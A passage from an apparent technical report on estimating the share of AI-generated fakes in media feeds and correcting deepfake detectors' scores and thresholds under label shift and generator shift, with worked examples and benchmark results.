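Saerens and colleagues introduced this procedure as a case of expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for estimating something when some data, here the labels, is missing. Correcting the scores is the expectation step, and averaging them is the maximization step. Each round raises the likelihood, which is how probable the whole batch would be if the assumed share were true. Saerens and colleagues warned that such a procedure can stop at a local peak. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar later proved in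 *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2020) that the log-likelihood is concave, which means any local peak is also the highest. So the starting value doesn't matter, as long as it isn't exactly 0 or 1.

In their main experiment, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equal classes, then drew test sets in which one class made up 10% to 90% of items. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7%. Correcting the scores with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true share. They also trained networks on three medical datasets with 50 cases per class and tested them where 20% of cases were positive. The correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast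 cancer, where the network had less room to improve.

Correcting the scores when the share of fakes hasn't changed does slight harm, because the estimated share is never exactly right. In the artificial data, it lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9% when the true share was still 50%. Saerens and colleagues therefore suggest first testing whether the share has changed. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using the new share, and it is compared with a chi-square distribution (with one degree of freedom for two classes). For the batch of 1,000, the statistic is about 40, far above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level. A batch of 100 with the same mix of scores would give only 4.0, so the operator should leave the scores alone or collect more items.

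### The confusion-matrix method

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use this table to estimate the new share of each class, a method they call black box shift estimation. In their example, a model learned to detect pneumonia when 0.1% of patients had it, and one week in January it flags 5% of patients. They suspect that the true share is even higher, because a model with an "obsolete prior" of 0.1% should miss many uncertain cases.

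Under label shift, the rates at which a detector flags fakes and real items don't change, so an operator can measure them on old labelled data and use them to estimate the new share of fakes from the share of items flagged. For two classes, this is the error-corrected count used earlier to measure prevalence. A calibrated detector that gives only the scores 0.1 and 0.9 must flag 90% of fakes and 10% of real items. It flagged 40% of the batch of 1,000, so the estimated share of fakes is (40 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 37.5%.

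EM gave the same answer because the detector has only two possible scores. With a wider range of scores, the methods differ because the confusion-matrix method counts scores of 0.55 and 0.99 as one flag each, whereas EM treats the higher score as much stronger evidence.

The confusion-matrix method works without calibrated scores, or any scores at all, so an operator can use it on the verdicts of a vision-language model. For example, given GPT-5.5's error rates on crisis footage, a "fake" verdict from it multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 5.5. If 11% of clips are fake, a clip it flags has about a 40% chance of being fake, and a clip it passes has nearly an 11% chance.

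### Calibrating first

EM treats the detector's scores as true probabilities, but modern neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose that a detector outputs 0.9 or 0.1, as before, but flags only 80% of fakes and 20% of real items. In a feed with 5% fakes, it flags 23% of items. EM then estimates that 16% of the feed is fake, while the confusion-matrix method uses the measured error rates and gets the correct 5%.

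Scoring more items wouldn't fix the 16%. Garg and colleagues proved that EM's error has two parts. One comes from the limited number of items and shrinks with the square root of that number, while the other comes from miscalibration and stays no matter how many items are scored. They also showed that, in a two-class example like this one, the miscalibration error is proportional to the share's distance from 50%, so it is largest when nearly everything is real or nearly everything is fake.

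Alexandari and colleagues recommend a remedy that they call bias-corrected calibration. For two classes it is the same as an older method, Platt scaling:

calibrated log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b

The operator fits a and b to labelled items that the detector didn't see in training. The factor a scales down overconfident scores, and b removes a constant bias towards "real" or "fake". Temperature scaling, a popular method, uses only a, so it can't remove that bias.

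The researchers compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by changing how common each class was in the test set. Under the most severe changes, with 8,000 test items, EM without calibration had nearly nine times the squared error of the better confusion-matrix variant. Temperature scaling barely helped, but bias-corrected calibration reduced EM's error to about a fifth of that variant's. On eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, though, uncalibrated EM estimated the shares better than the confusion-matrix methods did when the share of healthy scans fell from 73% to 50%. Even there, calibration increased EM's gain in diagnostic accuracy from 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points.

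Garg and colleagues then investigated why EM does better after calibration. They ran a version of it on only the detector's verdicts, with probabilities taken from the confusion matrix, and it did about as badly as black box shift estimation. With finely graded, calibrated scores, EM's squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. So the benefit comes from the extra information in the scores, and it hardly matters whether the method averages or solves equations.

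Researchers disagree about how to calculate the training share used in the formula. Alexandari and colleagues use the detector's average score on the held-out items, because EM then estimates no change when the share hasn't changed. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, got better results from counting the labels. For a detector of fakes calibrated with Platt scaling, the two methods give the same number, because fitting b by maximum likelihood makes the average score on the held-out items equal to the share of fakes among them.

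This also means that an operator doesn't need to know the share of fakes in the original training data. After calibration on a set in which half the items are fake, t in the formula is 50%, whatever the original share was. A vision-language model has no training share of fakes to look up, but if it gives ratings from 0 to 100, an operator can calibrate those on labelled clips and correct them the same way as a detector's scores.

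### Updating the prior one item at a time

Zhang and colleagues replace EM's repeated averaging with a running count of labels. Their method first assigns the items with the most confident scores their more probable labels, and counts those labels to estimate the new shares. It then goes through the remaining items from most to least confident. It corrects each score with the current estimate, assigns a label and adds it to the count, updating the estimate each time. Finally, it corrects and counts the whole batch again using the last estimate. The scores don't have to be as well calibrated as for EM, because only the label has to be right, not the exact probability.

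On CIFAR-10 with bias-corrected calibration, the new method's squared error was 15% to 71% lower than EM's. But without calibration, under severe shifts, its error was two to four times that of a regularized confusion-matrix method, which limits large corrections.

Counting labels is also risky when the detector is mediocre and fakes are rare. Suppose a detector gives only the scores 0.1 and 0.9, correctly calibrated for equal classes. In a feed with 5% fakes, it flags 14% of items. Correcting the scores for a 14% share still leaves each flagged item above 0.5, so the count stays at 14%, whereas EM would reach 5%. Real detectors give a range of scores, so this case is extreme, but a newsroom's detector is probably closer to it than a good classifier of handwritten digits or small photographs would be.

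Zhang and colleagues report a further problem, which affects all these methods. Under the most severe shifts, correcting the scores raised accuracy slightly but markedly lowered average recall across the classes (recall is the share of a class that the classifier catches). The same would happen in a feed with few fakes, where raising the threshold to 0.95 would make the detector raise fewer false alarms but miss more fakes. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is.

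### When prevalence moves from week to week

If the share of fakes keeps changing, the operator needs a new constant every week or even every day. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) starts by estimating the prevalence of fakes from a single item. For a detector that flags 90% of fakes and 10% of real items, a flagged item gives an estimate of (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or 112.5%, and an unflagged item gives −12.5%. Neither is a possible prevalence, but the average over many items is the right one. If 40% of items are flagged, the average is 37.5%.

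Choosing how many items to average is difficult because a short window gives a noisy estimate and a long one includes weeks when the share was different. The table shows this trade-off for this detector with 1,000 new clips a week and a current prevalence of about 20%. All figures are in percentage points, and the total error combines the noise (one standard error) with the lag.

| Window | Noise | Lag if the share rises 1 point a week | Total error | Lag if it rises 0.1 points a week | Total error |
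|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 2 weeks | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 4 weeks | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 8 weeks | 0.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 13 weeks | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A two-week window is best for the fast rise and one of about eight weeks for the slow one. But nobody knows how fast the share of synthetic war footage is rising, so an operator can't choose the window this way. Baby and colleagues avoid the choice with algorithms that combine averages over many different spans, relying on long ones while the share is steady and short ones when it changes. The algorithms don't need to know the speed of change in advance, and Baby and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. In their experiments, the algorithms often improved accuracy by 1% to 3% over the best alternatives.

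No algorithm can follow every possible change in the shares of real and fake media. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that if the shares can jump arbitrarily from one round to the next, an algorithm's total extra loss over a perfectly informed classifier can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The shares may jump like this in the first hours after an attack. An operator would probably do better to treat footage of the attack as a new population, with its own prior, than to wait for a running average to catch up.

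An alternative to a fixed window is to let old items fade, for example by giving each week 80% of the weight of the week after it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that this has the same trade-off, since slower fading reduces noise but delays the response. The paper also measures the effect of similarity between neighbouring items. On Elec2, a standard test stream, the variance of the faded average was nine times what it would have been for independent items, although some of this may be real change over time. If war clips were equally bunched, because many people post versions of the same few videos, 1,000 clips would give only as much information as about 110 independent ones, and the one-week noise in the table would rise from 1.7 points to about 5.

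Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, adapt EM to streams by updating the estimate after every item instead of going through the whole batch repeatedly. They also start from a prior over the shares. For two classes, this works like adding imaginary items to the count, such as 5 fakes and 95 real clips, and it keeps a handful of odd scores from moving the estimate too far. The method adjusts the number of imaginary items as data arrives. On image benchmarks, the streaming version's estimates were up to 12% closer to the true shares than those of earlier methods, and the batch version's were up to 40% closer.

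In *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, Alsulaimawi (2026) keeps the detector's likelihood ratios fixed and moves only the threshold. The method estimates the new prior, the share of fakes, from items on which the detector is confident, treating its verdicts as labels. This needs no human labelling, but it is partly circular. If the detector confidently passes a batch of fakes, the estimated share falls, the threshold rises, and more fakes get through. Alsulaimawi gives conditions under which the estimate converges, but an operator would still be wise to check a random sample by hand periodically.

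### Conditions for the correction to work

Estimating the share of fakes takes a large batch, especially when fakes are rare. Suppose that 5% of items are fake and the detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of real items. With 1,000 items, the 95% interval for the share is about 2% to 8%, so the corrected value of a 0.8 output could be between 9% and 25%. With 10,000 items, the interval narrows to about 4% to 6%, and the corrected value is between 15% and 20%.

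A few hundred labels from the new population can replace thousands of unlabelled items. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen items turn out to be fake, the share is between about 3% and 8%, regardless of how good the detector is. Sun and colleagues showed that shifting an already calibrated classifier takes far fewer new labels than recalibrating it from scratch. Under their bounds, reducing the error to a hundredth of its size takes about 100 times as many labels when shifting and 1,000 times as many when recalibrating.

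The detector also has to be reasonably accurate, because the confusion-matrix method divides by the gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates, and a small gap magnifies every error. The next table applies the error rates from the crisis-footage test to a feed of 10,000 clips, 11% of them fake.

| System | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | 95% margin on the estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
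| Detector in the worked batch | 90% | 10% | ±1 point |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4% | 27.6% | ±3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.4% | 0.8% | ±6 points |
| BusterX++ | about 6% | about 6% | no usable estimate |

These margins hold only if the operator knows the error rates exactly. GPT-5.5's false-positive rate comes from 1,830 real clips, and sampling error in that rate alone could move the estimate by another 10 points in either direction.

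The items in the batch must come from the same population as the items the operator wants to correct. A batch that mixed TikTok's children's videos with its fashion videos, for instance, would give a prior that suits neither.

Finally, real items and fakes must each look as they did when the detector's error rates were measured. Most of the experiments above can't test this condition, because they simulate shifts by resampling fixed datasets. If a new generator changes how fakes look, the methods can show a change in the share of fakes when there was none, and unlabelled scores alone may not reveal the error.

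Labels that arrive later can show whether only the share of fakes has changed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* splits a change in overall accuracy into a part due to the share of each class and a part due to performance within each class. A detector that catches 80% of fakes and passes 95% of real items is right about 94% of the time when 5% of items are fake, and 89% of the time when 40% are. That fall in accuracy comes entirely from the change in share. If a random sample of labelled items shows that the detector now catches only 50% of fakes, the fakes have changed too, and the operator has to measure the error rates again before trusting any estimate of the share.

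## Correcting a detector when the fakes have changed as well

When a new generator makes fakes both more common and harder to recognize, corrections for label shift attribute the whole change in a detector's output to a change in the share of fakes. If the new fakes score more like real footage, these methods count many of them as real and underestimate that share.

Suppose a detector flags 25% of real clips and 75% of fakes, and 10% of the clips in a feed are fake. It flags 30% of all clips, made up of 7.5% that are fake and 22.5% that are real. A year later 30% of the clips are fake, but they come from better generators and the detector catches only 40% of them. It still flags 25% of real clips. The flagged share is now 12% + 17.5%, or 29.5%, almost the same as before. An operator who still uses the old error rates would calculate

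(29.5 − 25) ÷ (75 − 25) = 9%

and conclude that fakes had become slightly rarer, although their share had tripled.

As long as the false-positive rate stays the same, the error follows a simple rule:

estimated share = true share × (new true-positive rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (old true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, the fraction is 15 ÷ 50, so the estimate is three-tenths of the true share. If the detector flagged the new fakes no more often than real clips, the estimate would be zero however many fakes there were. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) points out that the confusion-matrix formula is valid only under label shift, and expectation-maximization has the same limitation.

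The mistake also affects verdicts on individual clips. Using a 9% share of fakes and the old error rates, the operator would estimate that a clip that passes the detector has a 3% chance of being fake, when the true chance is 26%.

### Three years of fakes on X

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured how detection changed on pictures that people had posted online. Its dataset, CONVEX, pairs over 150,000 misleading posts on X with the Community Notes written about them between January 2021 and January 2026. Of these pairs, 66,135 include images and 86,131 include videos. The researchers classified the posts in two ways: by searching the notes for keywords, and by giving each post's text, media and note to Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. If the two labels disagreed, Gemma 3 classified the post again with the keyword label as a hint,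 and the researchers used the majority label.

| | Miscaptioned | Edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 60.2% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Videos | 75.6% | 9.3% | 12.8% |

These are shares of posts that someone considered misleading, so they can't serve as a prior for a whole feed. But the monthly counts show more fakes and new kinds of fakes arriving together. The number of notes about AI-generated media rose steadily and surged around the releases of generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

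To test detection, the researchers used all 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they had labelled AI-generated. For the real images, they used an equal number of miscaptioned ones from the same years. They ran three detectors (SPAI, RINE and B-Free) and three vision-language models (Gemma 3 27B, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini) without further training. All six caught a smaller share of the newer fakes. The table shows the four for which Chrysidis and colleagues give figures at both the start and the end of the period.

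| System | Fakes flagged, early 2023 | Fakes flagged, late 2025 | Real images flagged, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

False-positive rates stayed fairly stable. We can calculate them from the accuracy and the true-positive rate because half the test images are fake. RINE's rate was about 26% in early 2023 and 31% in late 2025, and Gemma 3's was about 31% at both times. (These half-yearly figures are approximate because the researchers balanced the test by year.) Under the bell-curve model, RINE's sensitivity (d') fell from about 1.3 to 0.2, and Gemma 3's from about 1.4 to 0.8. By late 2025, RINE could hardly separate real images from fakes, and changing its threshold would not have helped much.

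RINE's record resembles the worked example. Suppose someone had used its early-2023 error rates to estimate the share of fakes in late 2025, when the true share had risen from 10% to 30%. The estimate would have risen from 10% to only about 15%. Without the small rise in false alarms, the estimate would have fallen to 8%.

Some of the labels are wrong, but too few to explain the decline in RINE's true-positive rate. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels on images and 92% of the "miscaptioned" ones. If the other 9% of images labeled "AI-generated" were real, correcting for them would raise the true-positive rate to about 80% in early 2023 and 40% in late 2025, which would make the decline larger. Bad labels could account for the whole decline only if more than four-fifths of the images labeled "AI-generated" in late 2025 were real.

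The labels also aren't fully independent of the models in the test. Gemma 3 helped to assign them, and some notes cite answers from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence. Both could make the vision-language models look more accurate than they are. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have been trained on the older images. That would exaggerate the decline.

Selection by Community Notes is harder to correct for. The fakes in CONVEX are ones that somebody noticed, and the real images are ones that somebody reused to mislead, many of them old and repeatedly recompressed. A detector might do worse on fakes that nobody noticed and better on ordinary photographs, so the downward trend is better evidence than any single rate.

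### One constant for both changes

Yang and colleagues propose a way to correct for new fakes without retraining. They start from the amount that a detector's log-odds would have to change to be right for the new data:

required change = log(probability of the item among new fakes ÷ its probability among old fakes) + log-odds of the new share − log-odds of the training share

The last two terms correct for label shift. The first term is the class-conditional part, which normally differs from item to item. The researchers assume that it is roughly the same for every new fake, because a given generator tends to differ from older ones in consistent ways, such as smoother textures. They also assume that the share of fakes has changed by a fixed amount and that real images look as they did before. The expression then reduces to one constant, which an operator can estimate from a small sample.

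The assumption about the new fakes can only be approximately true. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so if every new fake were exactly twice as probable now as before, the new generator would be producing half of the old range of fakes and nothing unfamiliar. How good the approximation is depends on the detector and the fakes.

Yang and colleagues estimate the constant from 100 images by default, either with or without labels. With labels, they fit one smooth curve to the scores of the real images and another to those of the fakes, then choose the threshold that minimizes the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. Without labels, they set the threshold at the average score, because they expect the scores to form two humps with the average between them. They tested both methods on nine existing detectors.

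| Benchmark | Test fakes | Change in accuracy with labels | Change without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGCDetectBenchmark | 16 generators | +1.6 to +10.1 points | +0.9 to +7.8 points |
| GenImage | 8 generators | +4.9 to +16.2 points | +1.5 to +15.8 points |
| Chameleon | Images that people took for real | +0.3 to +9.2 points | −5.4 to +9.3 points |

The gains varied widely around these averages. On GenImage's fakes from GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, the labelled version raised RINE's accuracy from 53.2% to 97.3%. RINE's scores already separated real images from fakes almost perfectly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. On fakes from another generator, VQDM, the labelled version raised CNNSpot's accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.2%, and the unlabelled version lowered it to 40.1%. On Chameleon, no detector got above 68% with either version. The researchers' charts show that the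 scores for real and fake images overlap heavily there, so no single threshold can separate them.

Yang and colleagues also seem to have fitted a separate constant for each test set, and most of these sets contain fakes from only one generator. A feed contains fakes from many generators, and a constant that suits one may be wrong for another.

### When a new threshold is enough

A new threshold helps if the detector still gives most fakes higher scores than most real items. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on human paintings and on AI art from two older generators, then tested them on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 10,000 human paintings. The best detector, built on the vision model CLIP, caught 99.7% of the older fakes but only 56.8% of the new ones. It still flagged only 0.2% of the human paintings,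 and its AUC was 96.6%, so it gave most fakes higher scores than most paintings. Under the bell-curve model, a lower threshold could raise its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on fakes and on real items) from 78% to about 90%. The weakest detector had an AUC of 79.6%, and the same change would raise its balanced accuracy only from 67% to about 72%.

Results on recent video are much worse. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine deepfake detectors, all trained on an older set of face manipulations, on clips of people speaking in public. Of these clips, 271 were real and 2,420 came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The detectors' AUCs were 76% to 94% on an established benchmark of face fakes, but 44% to 70% on the new clips.

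On clips from xAI's Grok Imagine, a detector called Effort had an AUC of 13.6%, so a fake scored lower than a real clip about 86% of the time. Adding a constant to every score can't fix this, because it leaves their order unchanged. Reversing the scores wouldn't work either, because it would make the detector worse on text-to-video clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5, where its AUC was 68.8%. If a detector flags new fakes less often than real footage, the confusion-matrix estimate can turn negative.

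The shift can also vary within the output of one generator, contrary to what Yang and colleagues assumed. Thakur and colleagues found that the five art detectors caught, on average, 76% of the fake Japanese woodblock prints but only 34% of the fakes in the style of realism. A single constant fitted to all ten styles would suit neither of these two.

A revised threshold can be the best one available and still leave the detector's probabilities wrong. Suppose that scores follow two bell curves and that better fakes reduce d' from 2 to 1. Adding 1 to every log-odds would put the threshold in the best place for an even mix of real and fake. But an item that the detector used to score at 88% would now get 95%, when the correct probability is 82%. Because the scores now separate real from fake less well, the log-odds need to be scaled down as well as shifted. An operator who publishes probabilities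 should therefore refit both the multiplier and the constant in Platt scaling on recent labelled items.

### Why the method needs care when fakes are rare

The labelled version gives equal weight to the false-positive rate and the miss rate, which minimizes the number of errors if half of the items are fake. The calculation doesn't use the share of fakes in the new population, so the method adapts the threshold to changes in the fakes themselves but not to how common they are.

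At its old threshold, the CLIP detector for art misses 43% of the new fakes but flags almost no human paintings. At the balanced threshold, under the bell-curve model, it would miss about 10% of the new fakes and flag about 10% of human paintings.

| Share of fakes | Errors per 10,000 items, old threshold | Errors per 10,000 items, balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 990 |
| 11% | 490 | 990 |
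| 30% | 1,310 | 990 |
| 50% | 2,170 | 990 |

Lowering the threshold would reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 22% of the items were fake. If 1% were fake, it would catch 33 more fakes per 10,000 items but wrongly flag about 960 more paintings. An operator might accept that if a person reviewed every flag, but not if each flag led to a public label.

The remedy is to choose the threshold that minimizes

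share of fakes × miss rate + (1 − share of fakes) × false-positive rate

with extra weight on whichever error does more harm. This needs a current measurement of the share, and many more real items than the roughly 50 in a balanced sample of 100. If a threshold flags none of 50 real items, the true false-positive rate could still be about 6%, which would mean nearly 600 false alarms per 10,000 items in a feed that is almost entirely real.

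The unlabelled version has a worse problem, because its threshold, the average score, rises with the share of fakes when it should fall. Take a calibrated detector with a d' of 2, whose log-odds average +2 for fakes and −2 for real items. If half of the items are fake, the average is 0, which is also the best threshold (the one with the fewest errors). If 5% are fake, the average is −1.8, and a threshold there would flag 46% of real items, while the best threshold is +2.9. If the share then rose to 30%, the average would rise to −0.8, but the best threshold would fall to +0.8. This problem could not show up in the benchmarks, because about half of the images in each were fake (slightly fewer in Chameleon).

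### Deepfake-Eval-2024 and what followed

Benchmarks were already a poor match for circulating fakes in 2024. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged that year as possibly manipulated, on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. They tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium. The detectors' AUCs were 87% to 100% on the datasets from their original publications, but 43% to 63% on the new material.

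The abstract describes this as a fall of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, relative to the earlier AUCs. The paper's table supports the audio and image figures but gives about 41% for video. A detector that falls that far from a nearly perfect score is close to guessing.

Some errors leaned towards "fake". One image detector, UFD, caught 99.9% of the fakes by flagging nearly everything, although it had missed a third of the fakes in its original tests. The real images must therefore have differed from its earlier data as well, which contradicts the assumption that only the fakes change. Adding background music to speech made audio detectors miss more fakes. Even after further training on part of the new data, their miss rate was 26 percentage points higher on clips with music.

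The further training raised the best AUCs to 82% for video, 92% for audio and 73% for images. The best commercial systems were right on 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images. Of the images that the best commercial system flagged, 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Its AUC was 90%, so part of the problem may have been a high threshold. These figures are for difficult material, because people submitted what they couldn't judge for themselves.

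Later work qualified the results for images. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) trained a detector of the same type as UFD with better settings. It reached 81% accuracy, compared with 63% in the original study, and was almost as good as the best commercial system. But *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that most detectors from universities, government and industry still struggled with political deepfakes from social media.

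Any fixed collection goes out of date, including one from 2024. The *MNW benchmark* (2025), from Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS, is designed to avoid this by adding samples from new generators as they appear. It contains over 50,000 items, with a few from each of many generators. Microsoft dates the latest update to spring 2026. Newer training data also seems to preserve a detector's ability to rank fake images above real ones. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), five detectors trained on more recent fakes had average AUCs of 82% to 93% on 14 generators released after December 2024.

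### Telling more fakes from better fakes

An operator can't tell what has changed from the flagged share alone. The next table takes the detector from the start of this section, which flags 75% of fakes and 25% of real clips, and changes one or two things at a time.

| What has happened | Clips flagged | Fakes among flagged clips | Fakes among passed clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 10% fake | 30% | 25% | 4% |
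| More fakes (30%), which look the same | 40% | 56% | 13% |
| Better fakes (40% caught), still 10% | 27% | 15% | 8% |
| More fakes (30%) and better ones (40% caught) | 30% | 41% | 26% |
| Real clips have changed (35% flagged), still 10% fake | 39% | 19% | 4% |

The flagged share is almost the same whether fakes become more common or real clips change, but the share of fakes among the flagged clips is very different. When fakes become both more common and better, the flagged share stays at 30%, and the clearest sign is that the share of fakes among the clips that passed rises roughly sevenfold. An operator who checks only flagged clips would miss most of this change.

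The detector's scores can provide some evidence that the fakes have changed before anyone labels the new items. If only the share of fakes has changed, the new scores must be a mixture of the old scores for fakes and the old scores for real items. If there are more middling scores than any such mixture could produce, the fakes or the real items have changed. The new fakes in the study by Thakur and colleagues would probably have produced such a surplus, because their scores spread out and moved down. Finding no surplus is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, since fakes that score exactly like real footage would not produce one.

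Two control sets help narrow down the cause, though neither shows how many fakes are in the feed. The first contains recent footage from known cameras or agencies, downloaded from the platform after upload. If the detector flags more of it than before, either the real items or the platform's processing has changed. Yang and colleagues found that moderate JPEG compression alone cut the average accuracy of AIDE, one of their nine detectors, from 92.8% to 60.2%. The second set contains clips made with the newest generators. If the detector catches fewer of these than of last year's fakes, the fakes have become harder to detect.

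A recent sample of 300 flagged and 300 passed clips from the feed, labelled by hand, gives both a corrected prevalence and the detector's new error rates. Suppose reviewers find 122 fakes among the flagged clips and 77 among the passed ones, and the detector flags 29.5% of a large feed.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.295 × 122/300 + 0.705 × 77/300 | 30% | 26% to 34% |
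| True-positive rate | 0.295 × 122/300 ÷ prevalence | 40% | 34% to 46% |
| False-positive rate | 0.295 × 178/300 ÷ (1 − prevalence) | 25% | 23% to 27% |

The old prevalence of 10% and the old true-positive rate of 75% are both far outside these intervals, while the false-positive rate hasn't changed. The operator can conclude that there are more fakes, that they are harder to detect, and that the real clips look much as they did. If fakes are very rare, the sample will contain too few to measure the true-positive rate, so the operator will have to rely on the freshly generated clips instead.

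The reviewers have to trace where clips came from, because looking at them is no longer reliable. In the study by Shykula and colleagues, volunteers judging from five seconds of silent video recognized 52.6% of the fakes and called 24% of the real clips fake. With those error rates, reviewers of a sample with 11% fakes would label 27% of it fake. The volunteers answered "fake" about as often for clips that the generator LTX 2.3 had animated from a real first frame as they did for real footage. Three detectors had AUCs of about 80% or more on the same LTX 2.3 clips, so people and detectors must have relied on different cues.

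Chandra and colleagues looked for the original source of each item, consulted fact-checks, and only then examined the file for flaws. When the team's leader rechecked a tenth of the labels, disagreements between "real" and "fake" affected at most 2.1% of items in any medium. Most disagreements involved the answer "unknown". An operator can allow for unresolved clips by calculating everything twice, once counting them all as fake and once counting them all as real. Reviewers shouldn't see the detector's result, or its errors will end up in the labels.

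The right correction depends on the new error rates. If both match the old ones, only the share of fakes has changed, and the constant for label shift is enough. If the detector catches fewer fakes but its AUC on the sample is still high, the operator should refit the scores and choose a threshold for the measured share. (To calculate the AUC, the operator has to weight the flagged and passed clips by their shares of the feed.) If the AUC is near 50%, the detector needs retraining on newer fakes, and its flags shouldn't influence anyone's verdict until then.

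The new rates will go out of date too. RINE's true-positive rate on CONVEX fell by an average of about seven points every six months, so a figure measured a year earlier would typically have been about 14 points too high.

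## Training and equipping a model so that its prior can be changed

The corrections described so far apply to a detector that has already been trained. A developer who is still training one can make later correction easier by recording the share of fakes in the training data, giving the model the current share as an input, and rewarding it for accurate probabilities. Watermarks and signed file histories can also help by providing evidence so strong that the prior hardly matters.

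### The share of fakes in the training data

A developer can train on equal numbers of real and fake items, on the share expected in use, or on a share that varies from batch to batch. Equal numbers give the detector plenty of examples of both classes. Matching the expected share gives scores that people can read directly as probabilities until the share changes, but it leaves the detector few fakes to learn from when fakes are rare. Matching can also make a useless detector look accurate. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which uses review photos from an online marketplace, points out that with a 9% synthetic share, calling everything real gives 91% accuracy.

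In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared several ratios of fake to real images for their detector, FPD. With random sampling, FPD did much better on real images than on fakes, and a gap remained when each batch contained equal numbers of both. A ratio of five fakes to three real images gave the most even results. On the Chameleon test set, this ratio raised the share of fakes caught from 89.2% to 93.5% and lowered accuracy on real images from 96.3% to 94.3%. Given those figures, the change reduces total errors only if more than about 32% of the images are fake.

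In theory, a 5:3 ratio of fakes to real items adds 0.51 to every log-odds, which has the same effect as lowering a balanced detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.375. Jiang and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5, so we can't tell whether the extra fakes did anything a lower threshold wouldn't have.

No training ratio of fake to real images suits every feed, but an operator can correct for the ratio if the developer has recorded it. The training set of the *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) contains 100,000 real images and about 177,000 fakes, because the organizers used one to three generators to imitate each real image. A detector trained on all of it would start from a prior of 64%, which is unrelated to how common fakes are in any feed. Subtracting 0.57 from the log-odds of each prediction removes that prior. Without the counts, an operator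 would first have to recalibrate the detector on labelled items.

### Outputs that leave the prior to the user

This subtraction is a form of logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues introduced in 2021. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method shifts a classifier's outputs by amounts that depend on how common each class was in training. It also has a version for use during training:

score used in training = network's output + log(share of fakes in the batch ÷ share of real items in the batch)

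The formula supplies the log-odds of the batch's share of fakes, so the network only has to learn the likelihood ratio. For a clip with a likelihood ratio of 20, the network outputs the natural log of 20, or 3.00, in any batch. In a batch with 20% fakes, the clip's score should be 3.00 − 1.39 = 1.61 (an 83% probability of being fake). In a batch with 60% fakes, it should be 3.00 + 0.41 = 3.41 (97%).

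A detector trained this way can output the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the user. A newsroom and a photo app can then apply different priors to the same ratio, and each can update its prior when its share of fakes changes, without waiting for the developer. Training on batches with different known shares and reporting the ratio is a proposal, since Jiang and colleagues tested only fixed shares.

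A reported ratio still goes out of date when the fakes change, and it applies only to the kinds of real and fake items in the training data.

Xu and colleagues' detector learns without labelled fakes, so it has no class ratio to remove. An operator can choose its threshold using real images alone, for instance the score that only 1% of them exceed. This sets the false-positive rate for similar images without assuming a prior, but it doesn't show how many fakes the detector will catch.

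### Unlabelled fakes among the "real" images

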